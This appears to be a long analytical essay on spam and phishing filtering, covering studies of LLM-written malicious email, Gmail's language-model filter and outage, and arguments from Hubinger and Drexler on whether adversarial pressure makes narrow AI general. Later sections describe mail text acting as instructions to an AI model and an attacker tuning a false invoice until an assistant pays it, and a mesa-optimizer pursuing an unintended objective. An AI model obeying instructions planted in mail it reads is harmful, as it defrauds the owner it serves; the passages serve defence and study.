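Language models can easily rewrite spam in innocent language, which Graham had thought too hard for spammers' software. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often spammers use language models. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda, which supplied hundreds of thousands of malicious and unwanted messages it had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

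Nobody can be certain whether a person or a program wrote a particular email. The researchers addressed this by using mail from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. People almost certainly wrote those messages, so a detector that attributed one to a language model was making a mistake. The researchers calibrated three detectors on this early mail, ran them on the collection, and tested them on emails they had generated with language models.

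An invented example shows why this gives a minimum. Suppose that a detector flags 2% of the early mail and 52% of the mail from April 2025. The share that language models wrote is

share = (0.52 − 0.02) / (d − 0.02)

where d is the proportion of machine-written mail that the detector recognises. If it recognises all of it, the share is 51%. If it recognises only 80%, the share is 64%.

The researchers estimated with their most precise detector that language models had written at least about 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise (BEC) messages in April 2025. Digit.fyi, a technology news site, reports that the spam figure rose steadily until early 2024, jumped that March, and fluctuated from July.

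Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) found that the new messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes but were no more urgent in tone. In *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), the study's lead author said that attackers were mainly improving their writing "rather than altering attack strategies". Spammers also sent reworded versions of the same message. Barracuda thought they were testing which wording worked best, as advertisers do. Rewording also gives every copy a different checksum, which spammers of the 2000s achieved by adding random words.

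These estimates cover only mail that one company's filter caught, mostly sent to people in countries where English is widely spoken. If language models help spam get past the filter, the sample underrepresents spam written with them. The headline about "your inbox" is misleading because the study could not count spam that reached inboxes undetected. The method also assumes that the detector mislabels human writing as rarely in 2025 as it did in 2022.

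More recent FBI figures count complaints rather than messages. In 2025, only 135 BEC complaints, or 0.5%, mentioned AI, with losses of about $30 million. If language models had written 14% of the messages behind all of that year's BEC complaints, nearly 3,500 complaints would have involved AI. But the FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only when the victim brings up AI, as the news site PPC Land pointed out, and victims can rarely tell whether a scammer used it.

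*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* measured how much language models can help an attacker. A program searched the web for each of 7,700 participants' email addresses and had a language model write a message based on what it found. Participants clicked on these messages almost three times as often as on generic phishing. The generic messages did equally well whether a person or a language model had written them, so the advantage came from the personal details, not better prose. The personalisation cost very little. BEC used to be a low-volume crime partly because somebody had to research each victim, which is becoming less necessary.

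Filters can't simply block everything a language model has written, because many honest people evidently use the same tools as spammers. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages that automated programs could visit in August 2026 contained text written by a language model, though email may differ from the web.

### Google's language model

Google announced in December 2024 that Gmail had begun using a large language model trained on phishing, malware and spam. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) reports that this model by itself raised the amount of spam blocked by 20%, and that it goes through 1,000 times as many of users' spam reports each day.

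Wen also put Gmail's overall block rate above 99.9%, so the 20% can't mean that Gmail as a whole stopped a fifth more of the same spam. Perhaps it refers to spam that Gmail had previously missed, as the 38% for RETVec seems to. If the old filter missed 1,000 of every million spam messages, the new model would catch 200 of them and raise the catch rate from 99.90% to 99.92%. Or perhaps the model blocked 20% more than an older component, and other parts of the filter would have caught much of that extra spam anyway. Google published neither the starting figure nor the effect on false positives.

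Users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, despite what Wen called a massive surge in traffic. This figure is more informative because it reflects what reached people. However, Wen credited several new features with the improvement, and Google's rules for bulk senders also took effect between the two seasons.

Wen's claims are weak evidence that the filter uses general reasoning, because Google trained the model on examples of the task. A model trained on millions of labelled scams may recognise new ones the same way any other good classifier does. Google also did not say how often it retrained the model.

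The figure for user reports concerns a different job, the review of reports that analysts do after delivery. A language model that does this well could spot false "Not Spam" votes from a spammer's own accounts and give the next round of training cleaner labels. It might even figure out a spammer's new trick by reasoning. The filter for incoming mail would still learn the trick from labels, though sooner, and the first recipients would still get the message.

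### Prompted models and trained classifiers

To test whether a language model can recognise spam without training for the task, researchers prompt it with a message and an instruction, then compare its answer with the correct label. Many report an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of flagged messages that were spam with the share of spam that the model flagged.

The first two rows of the table show results from earlier work, cited in *AURA* (2026), on SpamAssassin's public mail collection. The other rows show tests of smaller models from *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026). None of the models had any training for the task.

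| Model | Test mail | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SpamAssassin | .95 |
| Flan-T5 | SpamAssassin | .90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SpamAssassin | .79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SpamAssassin | .57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Modern phishing | .52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Enron | .44 |

GPT-4's score is impressive for a model that nobody had trained to filter mail. But the SpamAssassin collection dates from the early 2000s and is available online, so GPT-4's training data may include some of the messages. The small Llama model did much worse on more recent phishing, and its accuracy on the Enron mail was only 49%.

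Training seems to help small models a great deal. *AURA* cites a study in which two small language models, trained on labelled mail, scored .97 to .98 at telling phishing, other spam and legitimate mail apart. A language model trained this way is another learned classifier, though it handles language better than one that counts words. In *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era*, Thapa, Chahal and colleagues (2025) found small language models less accurate than conventional classifiers, but thought the language models showed promise at detecting subtle contextual clues.

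Larger models have improved since GPT-4. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports accuracy above 90% for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. It also warns that text in a message can influence a model that reads it.

A prompted model can explain its verdict, which a word-counting filter can't usefully do. *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025) asked models to say whether a message was malicious, name the technique and justify the answer. The justifications were good when they came in the right format, but they are weaker evidence of reasoning than they seem, because a model may give a reason other than the one behind its verdict. Earlier research has also found that a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee a correct classification.

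### False positives on unfamiliar mail

Accuracy and F1 scores can hide an error rate that no mail provider would accept. Malik, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*, gave 1,500 labelled emails to three prompted language models and to Jev, a commercial model that returns only a label and a confidence value. Jev did best, with 79.67% accuracy, and caught 98% of the phishing. But only 71.43% of the messages it flagged were phishing, so it flagged 290 of the 760 legitimate messages (38%).

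This was a poor test of whether models understand what a message is for, because they never saw the body of the message. They received the sender's address, the subject line and a few facts, such as the length and the number of spelling mistakes. Malik and colleagues concluded that all four systems needed more testing before anyone used them on their own.

*CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison. It considers an organisation, such as a hospital, that has no labelled legitimate mail of its own because privacy rules make it hard to collect. The organisation trains a classifier on old public mail and sets the threshold so that the classifier flags 1% of the legitimate messages in that collection.

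On newer mail, such classifiers flagged between 20.2% and 22.9% of legitimate messages. At that rate, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get more than 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. The classifiers still ranked phishing above legitimate mail quite well, and they worked properly with thresholds set on the new mail. The old thresholds failed because the legitimate mail had changed, not because the attackers had.

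Hakim and colleagues built a filter whose score doesn't depend on legitimate mail. A small model turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program compares this list with those of known phishing messages. The main part of the score is

n = 0.65 × a + 0.35 × m

where a is the similarity to the closest known message and m is the average for the closest three. If those similarities are .90, .80 and .70, the score is .865. Legitimate mail affects only the threshold.

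This filter caught 86.4% of the phishing and flagged 5.4% of legitimate messages. This was a big improvement, but the false positive rate was still more than five times what was intended. Adding harmless text could also make a message look less like known phishing, much as good words got spam past earlier filters. The researchers countered this by scoring each stretch of about 500 characters separately and using the highest score.

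A prompted language model with 70 billion weights separated phishing from legitimate mail better than this filter when few false positives were allowed. It did not rely on an old collection of legitimate mail, which could have skewed its results. This supports the case for general models, but the evidence comes from one model and one main collection of recent mail.

It does not cover the message to Anna, because the study excluded authenticated mail from compromised accounts. Such messages are also rare, so even a low error rate can produce far more false alarms than there are frauds. If the hospital receives one a week and its filter meets the 1% limit, staff will see 700 false alarms for each real fraud.

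### New campaigns without new labels

General reasoning should be most useful when attackers change their messages and nobody has retrained the filter. Several studies suggest that traditional classifiers handle this better than expected. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on phishing from 2005 to 2014 and tested them on phishing from 2015 to 2024, correcting spelling mistakes and splitting joined words before classification. The best reported accuracy was 94.26%, with an F1 score of 84.39%.

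If both figures describe the same classifier, and the F1 score is for phishing, it caught about 93% of the phishing and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the legitimate mail. The first result is remarkable for a classifier that had seen no phishing from the previous decade, but the second would make it unusable on its own. All the legitimate messages came from Enron and were at least twenty years old when the study appeared, so the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise Enron's office mail.

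Studies disagree on whether phishing is harder to detect after a language model rewrites it. *AURA* cites tests in which Gmail, SpamAssassin, the commercial filter Proofpoint and several classifiers all did much worse on rewritten phishing. Thapa and colleagues found that rewriting could worsen detection by both language models and conventional classifiers. But Hakim and colleagues found that it did not help phishing escape trained classifiers or filters that compare meanings, as long as the legitimate mail stayed similar. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes a detector that scored 91% on 333 targeted messages written by a language model, although it was trained only on classic phishing and legitimate mail.

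The studies used different filters and different mail, so they don't show which result is typical. Some published scores are also too high because near-copies of the test messages were in the training data. Hakim and colleagues examined DataPhish 2025, which contains original emails and several rewritten versions of each. If a researcher splits it at random, 96% of the test messages have another version of the same email in the training set.

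A convincing test of general reasoning would use only spam campaigns that began after the model's training and the filter's last update. It would also include legitimate messages that make the same requests as the fraudulent ones, such as real changes of bank details. Otherwise, a model that flagged every mention of a bank account could seem to understand fraud.

### The price of reading every message

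Jev was the cheapest system that Malik and colleagues tested, at $0.015103 per 1,000 messages, or about $15 per million. In the opening example, a spammer earned $3 per million messages when the filter stopped 99% of them. Screening the spam would cost the provider about five times what it earned the spammer. Jev's price was for short summaries, and full messages would cost more.

Speed is a problem too. CyberCane checked a message in 0.20 seconds, and the model with 70 billion weights took 14 to 24 times as long, about three to five seconds. If each copy of that model handled one message at a time, a service with a billion messages a day would need 32,000 to 56,000 copies running constantly. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* describes classifiers that take less than a thousandth of a second per message on an ordinary processor.

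The obvious way to reduce the computation is to let a simpler filter handle the easy cases and send only doubtful messages to the language model. If 1% of the mail is doubtful, the same service needs only 320 to 560 copies of the model. This works for a strange new advertisement or a clumsy imitation of a bank. But the simpler filter would deliver the message to Anna without sending it to the language model, because the words, the sender and the authentication all look good. The operator could instead send the model every message that asks for a payment or gives new bank details, whoever the sender is, but an engineer would have to think of that rule in advance.

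## Where the explanations conflict, and what the case says about narrow AI

The evidence conflicts on three questions that affect how far a provider can trust simple filters to pick out the mail that needs a closer reading: whether spam is getting harder to detect or only keeps changing, how well a filter can work when the text shows no sign of spam, and what happens when one part of the filter stops working.

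### Harder to detect, or only different?

A filter can get worse over time for two reasons. Spammers may have changed their messages so that the filter's weights no longer fit them, in which case retraining on newly labeled messages will fix it. Or the messages may contain less of the evidence the filter uses, in which case it will do worse even after retraining.

Fernando and Komninos's results on phishing links offer a rough way to separate the effect of outdated training data from that of harder addresses. Their 2016 classifier's detection rate was 20.4 percentage points lower on 2021 addresses than on 2016 addresses. A classifier trained on 2021 addresses did 12.5 points better on them, so fresh labels would have recovered that much of the drop. The other 7.9 points suggest that the addresses had become harder for this method to detect, though the yearly collections may have differed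 in other ways.

The TREC tests suggest otherwise, because learning filters given fresh labels did as well on new mail as on old. But that comparison stops in 2007, when even people with access to both TREC's results and Hotmail's mail couldn't tell whether spammers were making progress or just cycling through the same tricks.

Some later spam looks like rotation. Image spam came back in 2013 after five years at low levels. The false bank notice of August 2026 hid its address in digits, and Graham had found in 2003 that numbers in a link scored at least as high as any other token.

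The best evidence that detection became harder is business email compromise, especially from hijacked accounts, where a few messages do much of the damage. Spam could therefore have stayed as easy to catch as before on average while the most damaging messages became harder to catch, and an overall catch rate would not show it.

Filters also affect which spam people keep sending. If a filter makes the clumsiest spam unprofitable, the remaining spam will be harder to detect on average, even if no spammer has learned anything.

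A large provider could settle whether spam has become harder to filter or has only changed. It would need a sample of mail from every year, including frauds that came to light weeks later. It would choose a few learning methods, train each on the labels available the day before, and hold the false positive rate constant. A miss rate that rose over the years would mean spam had become harder for those methods, while a level rate would mean it had only changed. The provider would need to count misses both by number and by money lost. Outsiders can't run this test because nobody can publish that much private mail.

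### When the text gives nothing away

Language models can make spam sound like any kind of message, so it matters how much spam a filter could still detect if the wording gave no clues. Katyal (2026) asked a similar question about bots (automated social media accounts) in *Account-history features for social bot detection*.

The study used three random forest classifiers and 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. The first classifier used 12 features of the text in each account's profile and in a single post, such as the number of links and hashtags. The second used 24 features of the account itself, including its age, its numbers of followers and posts, how much of the profile the owner had filled in, and the form of the user name. The third used both sets.

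The main measure was AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a classifier gives a random bot a higher bot score than a random human account. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Katyal trained the classifiers on 70% of the accounts and tested them on the rest. A program then rewrote the bots' posts. It reduced the number of links, hashtags and mentions to levels typical of human posts, and removed long runs of capitals and repeated exclamation marks. In a harsher test, the program replaced the text features with values drawn from human accounts.

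| Features used | Original posts | Rewritten posts | Text features replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.842 | 0.785 | 0.466 |
| Account history | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.978 |

Guessing could easily produce a score of 0.466 on a test with 314 bots and 416 human accounts, though Katyal describes it as well below chance. The text had become useless for telling them apart. The account features were bound to keep their score of 0.981, because rewriting a post doesn't change the age of the account. The informative findings are how well those features did in the first place and the gain of only 0.003 from adding the text.

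But the test may have been unusually easy. Of the human accounts, 46% had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, and Twitter did not yet sell badges. A typical human account had nearly 10,000 followers, while a typical bot had fewer than 200. The classifier was partly separating well-known people from obscure accounts, so it might do worse on ordinary users. The data are from 2017 and 2018, and the rewriting did not involve a language model.

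The study is only an analogy for email. Twitter has a record of when each account was created and everything it has done since. A mail server receiving a message from another company's system gets an address and a domain, and may have no previous record of either. SNARE, which also didn't use the text, did much worse on addresses that weren't in its training data.

Katyal's classifiers also judged accounts, whereas a mail filter judges messages. Anna's lawyer has an old account with years of honest mail, and one fraudulent message from it would hardly change the account's features. Katyal excludes stolen accounts from the study's threat model and accepts that a determined attacker can buy old accounts with a believable history.

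An AUC of 0.981 also means different things in the two settings. TREC measured error as 1 minus the AUC. By that measure, the account features had an error of 1.9%, about five times the worst figure in the TREC table. At the standard threshold, they flagged 14 of the 416 human accounts, or 3.4%, and few people would accept a mail filter that hid legitimate messages at that rate.

Katyal recommends that operators remove the text features from a working classifier and measure how much worse it gets. A mail provider could run this test, then repeat it with the text restored and the sender's record removed. It would have to measure the results separately for advertisements, imitations of banks from new domains, and fraud from hijacked accounts. Hao and colleagues' results suggest that a filter would still catch much of the bulk spam without the text, but it could not catch the message to Anna.

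### When part of Gmail's filter failed

On 24 January 2026 Gmail delivered some messages without all of its usual spam checks. Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) states that the problem lasted 4 hours and 53 minutes, starting at 5:02 a.m. Pacific time. An overload caused it, and the report mentions no attack.

It began with a temporary error in a component that analyses incoming mail. The system was designed to retry after such errors, and the retries overwhelmed the spam checks. Suppose, for example, that the checks can handle 120 messages a second and normally receive 100. An error makes 40 fail, and the system retries each one twice in the next second. The checks now receive 180 requests and reject 60, which return as 120 extra attempts, so the load rises to 220. The load keeps growing even if the original error is over.

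Automated monitoring alerted engineers after ten minutes. They added capacity, limited retries and switched off some functions, including one that analysed messages. Meanwhile, Gmail put a banner on affected messages warning that it had not scanned them for spam, unverified senders or harmful software. Some mail arrived up to ten minutes late.

Accounts differ on how much users noticed. The Independent's *Google confirms Gmail filtering issue as users are flooded with warning emails* (2026) describes complaints about promotional mail filling inboxes. According to TechRadar's *Gmail issues saw it go a little haywire*, some users also saw spam presented as legitimate mail, and late messages caused trouble for people waiting for login codes. Google said it had lost no mail and delivered none "erroneously". It may have meant that no message went to the wrong person, which could be true even if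 spam reached inboxes.

The incident does show that Gmail delivers a message with a warning when it can't finish checking it, which fits the general view that losing legitimate mail is worse than letting spam through. It also shows that a filter's ability to check mail depends on ordinary engineering as well as on the quality of its classifier. This matters for language models because they need so much computing power. Google plans to protect its spam checks in future overloads by dropping less critical work first. If a provider classed a slow language model as less critical, the filter would lose its most thorough check when the system was busiest.

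The report doesn't show which part of the filter normally stops the most spam. It doesn't give the number of unchecked messages, the amount of spam that got through, or the checks that each message missed. With those figures, Google could have used the failure as an experiment, comparing user reports for messages that missed only the text analysis with those for messages that missed only the sender checks, though the banner might have distorted the results by making people more suspicious.

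### From hostile messages to general abilities

People have long suspected that the contest over spam would lead to something more intelligent than a spam filter. The blog post *Spam Will Lead To Artificial Intelligence* (2004) predicted an escalation in which filters would analyse grammar, spammers would generate better sentences, and filters would then get better at understanding context. Techdirt's *Small Step For Spam, Giant Leap For AI?* reports the view that the battle could advance AI because spam is a sort of Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person. Language Log's *The case of the missing spamularity* quotes a bolder version, which compares the two sides to predators and prey and predicts that online conversation will fill with programs posing as people, but the post disputes its premises.

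These predictions were about AI research in general. Among people who work on AI safety, a related argument concerns the deployed system:

1. A system whose opponents can send it anything does better if it can handle inputs unlike those in its training.
2. Training a system to handle such inputs may give it general problem-solving abilities, or turn it into something that pursues an objective of its own.
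3. A service that people built for one bounded task may therefore not stay narrow.

The step from the first premise to the second assumes that the system has to handle novelty itself. If something outside the system can do so with fewer resources, there is much less reason for training to produce general abilities in it.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the most careful version of the second premise, though it doesn't discuss spam. It calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Graham's filter and a logistic regression filter aren't optimizers either, because they only combine numbers. The program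 that trains a spam filter is an optimizer, since it searches for good weights.

Training can, in principle, produce a system that is itself an optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. They worry that its objective may match the intended one in training but differ elsewhere. For example, a program trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might have learned the objective of reaching red things. In a maze with blue doors, it could then navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

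Learned optimization and general reasoning are separate possibilities, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. A chess program that searches through moves is an optimizer, but a narrow one. A language model might work out a new fraud without containing an optimizer in this sense. Either property would make a spam filter less like a simple classifier.

### Why varied situations might favour search

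Hubinger and colleagues explain with a small model why varied situations could lead training to produce an optimizer. Suppose that there are N kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different response. Training has P units of effort to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on giving the system the ability to do x units of searching for itself, and it divides the rest among the N situations. The effort applied to each situation is then

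(P − f(x)) / N + x

Only the work done in training is divided by N, because the system can devote all its own searching to the situation it is in. In an invented example, P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x².

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Effort per situation without search | Effort per situation with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 500 | 500.05 |
| 20 | 1 | 50 | 50.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

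Search is practically useless with two kinds of situation, but with 200 it doubles the effort applied to each one, and all of the training effort should go into it. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

Hayes thought that "Viagra" alone had at least a million usable spellings, but most of them don't need different responses, because a filter can block them based on the link, the sender or the rest of the message. The N for spam is therefore smaller than the number of spellings suggests.

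Retraining reduces N further. Suppose that spammers use 200 tricks over ten years but only 20 in any one month. A provider that trains a new filter every month, with the full 1,000 units each time, can apply 50 units to each current trick without search. A filter that had to cope with all 200 from the start would manage only 10, even with search. The disadvantage of retraining is that a new trick works until the next round, although for most spam that was soon enough. Hubinger and colleagues note that a mesa-optimizer can adjust at once to a novel situation, whereas training can change the system only afterwards.

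The other considerations in "Risks from Learned Optimization" mostly suggest that a spam filter would stay simple. A limit on running time favours rules worked out in advance, and a mail filter has very little time for each message. A system that learns a separate answer for each input can never be a mesa-optimizer, and a table of domain scores is close to such a system. Even when search would help, gradual training may not produce it, because a partly developed search procedure may be no better than none.

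However, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people may require a system to reason about how they pursue their aims, and that it could reuse this ability to pursue aims itself. A filter might need to predict people to work out why a lawyer has asked for money to go to a new account, but it hardly needs to do so to catch advertisements.

### Why optimization can keep a system narrow

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives reasons to expect the opposite of erosion. He argues that AI could become generally capable as a large collection of services, each with bounded tasks, without any single agent that has broad goals. The more developers optimize a system for one task, the less it will be able to do anything else, because unused abilities cost money. He compares this with the trade-off between speed and passenger capacity in racing cars and buses.

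This holds only if the task has limits and the developers count computing and side effects against a system. Spam filtering meets the first condition fairly well. It also meets much of the second, since a service that handles a billion messages a day has a strong reason to save computing on each one.

Drexler also argues that if developers penalise waste, a system that can use an efficient outside resource will not develop the same ability internally. Filters had several such resources. A classifier didn't need to work out who owned a domain or whether its owner had sent spam yesterday, because it could look up a score.

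Another of his examples is learning from many users at once. Self-driving cars can send their driving data to a central program, which improves the software for the whole fleet. If the developers correct each new error promptly, any particular car is very unlikely to be the first to meet it. Gmail's users protected one another similarly by reporting spam.

Hubinger and colleagues mention building many separate AI services as a possible way to make mesa-optimizers less likely, so the two works are closer than they may seem. Drexler sees no sharp boundary between agents and other systems, and warns that several connected services could begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

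### What made simple filters good enough

Spam filtering is a counterexample to the strong claim that years of inventive opposition are enough to make a narrow system general. Simple classifiers worked under attack for decades, and their designs left no room for learned search. Spam filtering doesn't refute the weaker claim that opposition may make some systems general. The record suggests that four conditions allowed filters to stay simple.

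Gmail's filter got feedback quickly. Gmail defined spam as whatever users reported as spam, and Hearn liked this definition because it was exact enough to program but vague enough to cover anything spammers invented. The system could start learning from a new trick even if engineers hadn't foreseen it.

Errors also did little harm, at least when the filter let ordinary spam through. If 10,000 people each spend a second deleting a message, they lose less than three hours in total, worth about $56 at $20 an hour. The average loss from business email compromise in 2025 was roughly 2,200 times that. Blocking a legitimate message can do far more harm, but the recipient can at least retrieve it from the junk folder.

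Spammers who made a few dollars per million messages had to send many copies, and the early ones helped filters recognise the rest. People also supplied the reasoning that filters lacked.

These conditions support one another. Fast feedback is useful only if the attacker sends enough messages for early reports to protect later recipients, and a provider can safely wait for reports only if the first errors do little harm.

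### Where those conditions fail

The table compares bulk spam with two other cases. One is fraud against a chosen victim, as in the message to Anna. The other is a language-model assistant that reads its owner's mail and can answer messages, change appointments or make payments.

| Condition | Bulk spam | Targeted fraud | Assistant that acts on mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast feedback | Users report it within minutes or hours | The victim may notice only after paying | The owner may never see the message |
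| Cheap, reversible errors | Usually | No, though banks can recover some money | Depends on what the assistant may do |
| Attacker needs volume | Yes | No | Not if one success pays enough |
| People supply the reasoning | Engineers and analysts | The victim, if she telephones | Only if the assistant has to ask |

Targeted fraud fails the first three conditions almost completely. One person's report can't protect the next victim if that victim gets a different message from a different hijacked account. But the attacker may reuse a bank account, as in the fraud against the Oregon city office, so a shared record of bank accounts used in fraud can provide some of the protection that domain scores provide against spam.

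Ordinary spam has to persuade a person, but a message to an AI assistant might only need to contain text that the model treats as an instruction. Researchers have warned that even a model whose only job is to classify mail can be influenced by what it reads. If the model can also act, the attack may succeed before any person has looked at the message.

Suppose an assistant may pay invoices of up to $500 without asking. An attacker could buy the same assistant and privately adjust a false invoice until the assistant paid it, much as spammers tested messages on their own copies of SpamAssassin. One successful invoice would earn more than a million delivered spam messages earned in the opening example. Other filters would have a good chance of recognising the copies if the attacker sent the invoice to a million people, but they might not if he sent it to only ten.

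The owner can restore some of the missing conditions. Requiring the assistant to ask before paying a new account brings back human judgement. Delaying payments by a day makes an error reversible, and a low payment limit keeps the loss small. None of these measures requires the model to recognise the fraud. Drexler makes the related point that a system can have broad knowledge and still work on a limited task, because its developers can control the information and resources it receives. Limiting an assistant's permissions may therefore matter more than limiting its abilities.

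### Were general models simply not available?

A sceptic can reply that filters stayed simple because nothing better was available. In 2002 nobody could buy a program that understood a letter from a lawyer, however useful it would have been. Drexler's report appeared only a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. On this view, we can't infer from the long use of simple classifiers how hostile messages would affect a more capable system.

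The timing supports this reply. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a large language model in Gmail's filter 25 months later. That was a short delay, given that Google had managed without one for nearly two decades. If outside adaptation had been sufficient, Google would have had little reason to add the model.

The reply also shows a limit of the counterexample. Hubinger and colleagues expect learned optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and they note that a model's size limits the complexity of what it can learn. A logistic regression filter couldn't have developed a search procedure under any amount of pressure. The history of spam filtering therefore provides evidence about whether a defence can manage without generality inside the filter, but little evidence about whether training against spammers would produce generality in a model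 large enough to contain it.

Even with this reply, the argument as a whole fails, because the general abilities in Gmail's new filter needn't have come from years of fighting spammers. Large language models get their broad abilities mostly from training on large amounts of ordinary text, and Google's further training on phishing, malware and spam made its model more specialised. If Gmail's filter has become less narrow, it is probably because engineers installed a different kind of component. People who want a service to stay narrow should therefore watch what its developers put into it at least as closely as what it might learn from its opponents.

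General models are now available, but their cost gives providers a reason to keep simple filters for most mail. We would expect this if Drexler is right, but it also fits the sceptic's reply, since language models may become cheap enough to read every message.

Researchers could test the second premise directly by giving two copies of a language model the same amount of training, one on a fixed collection of spam and the other against opponents who kept inventing new tricks. They would then test both copies on spam campaigns absent from their training and on unrelated problems, such as planning a journey. If the argument is right, the second copy should do better on both. If Drexler is right and the researchers penalise wasted computing, it should improve only on spam, and perhaps get worse at planning journeys.
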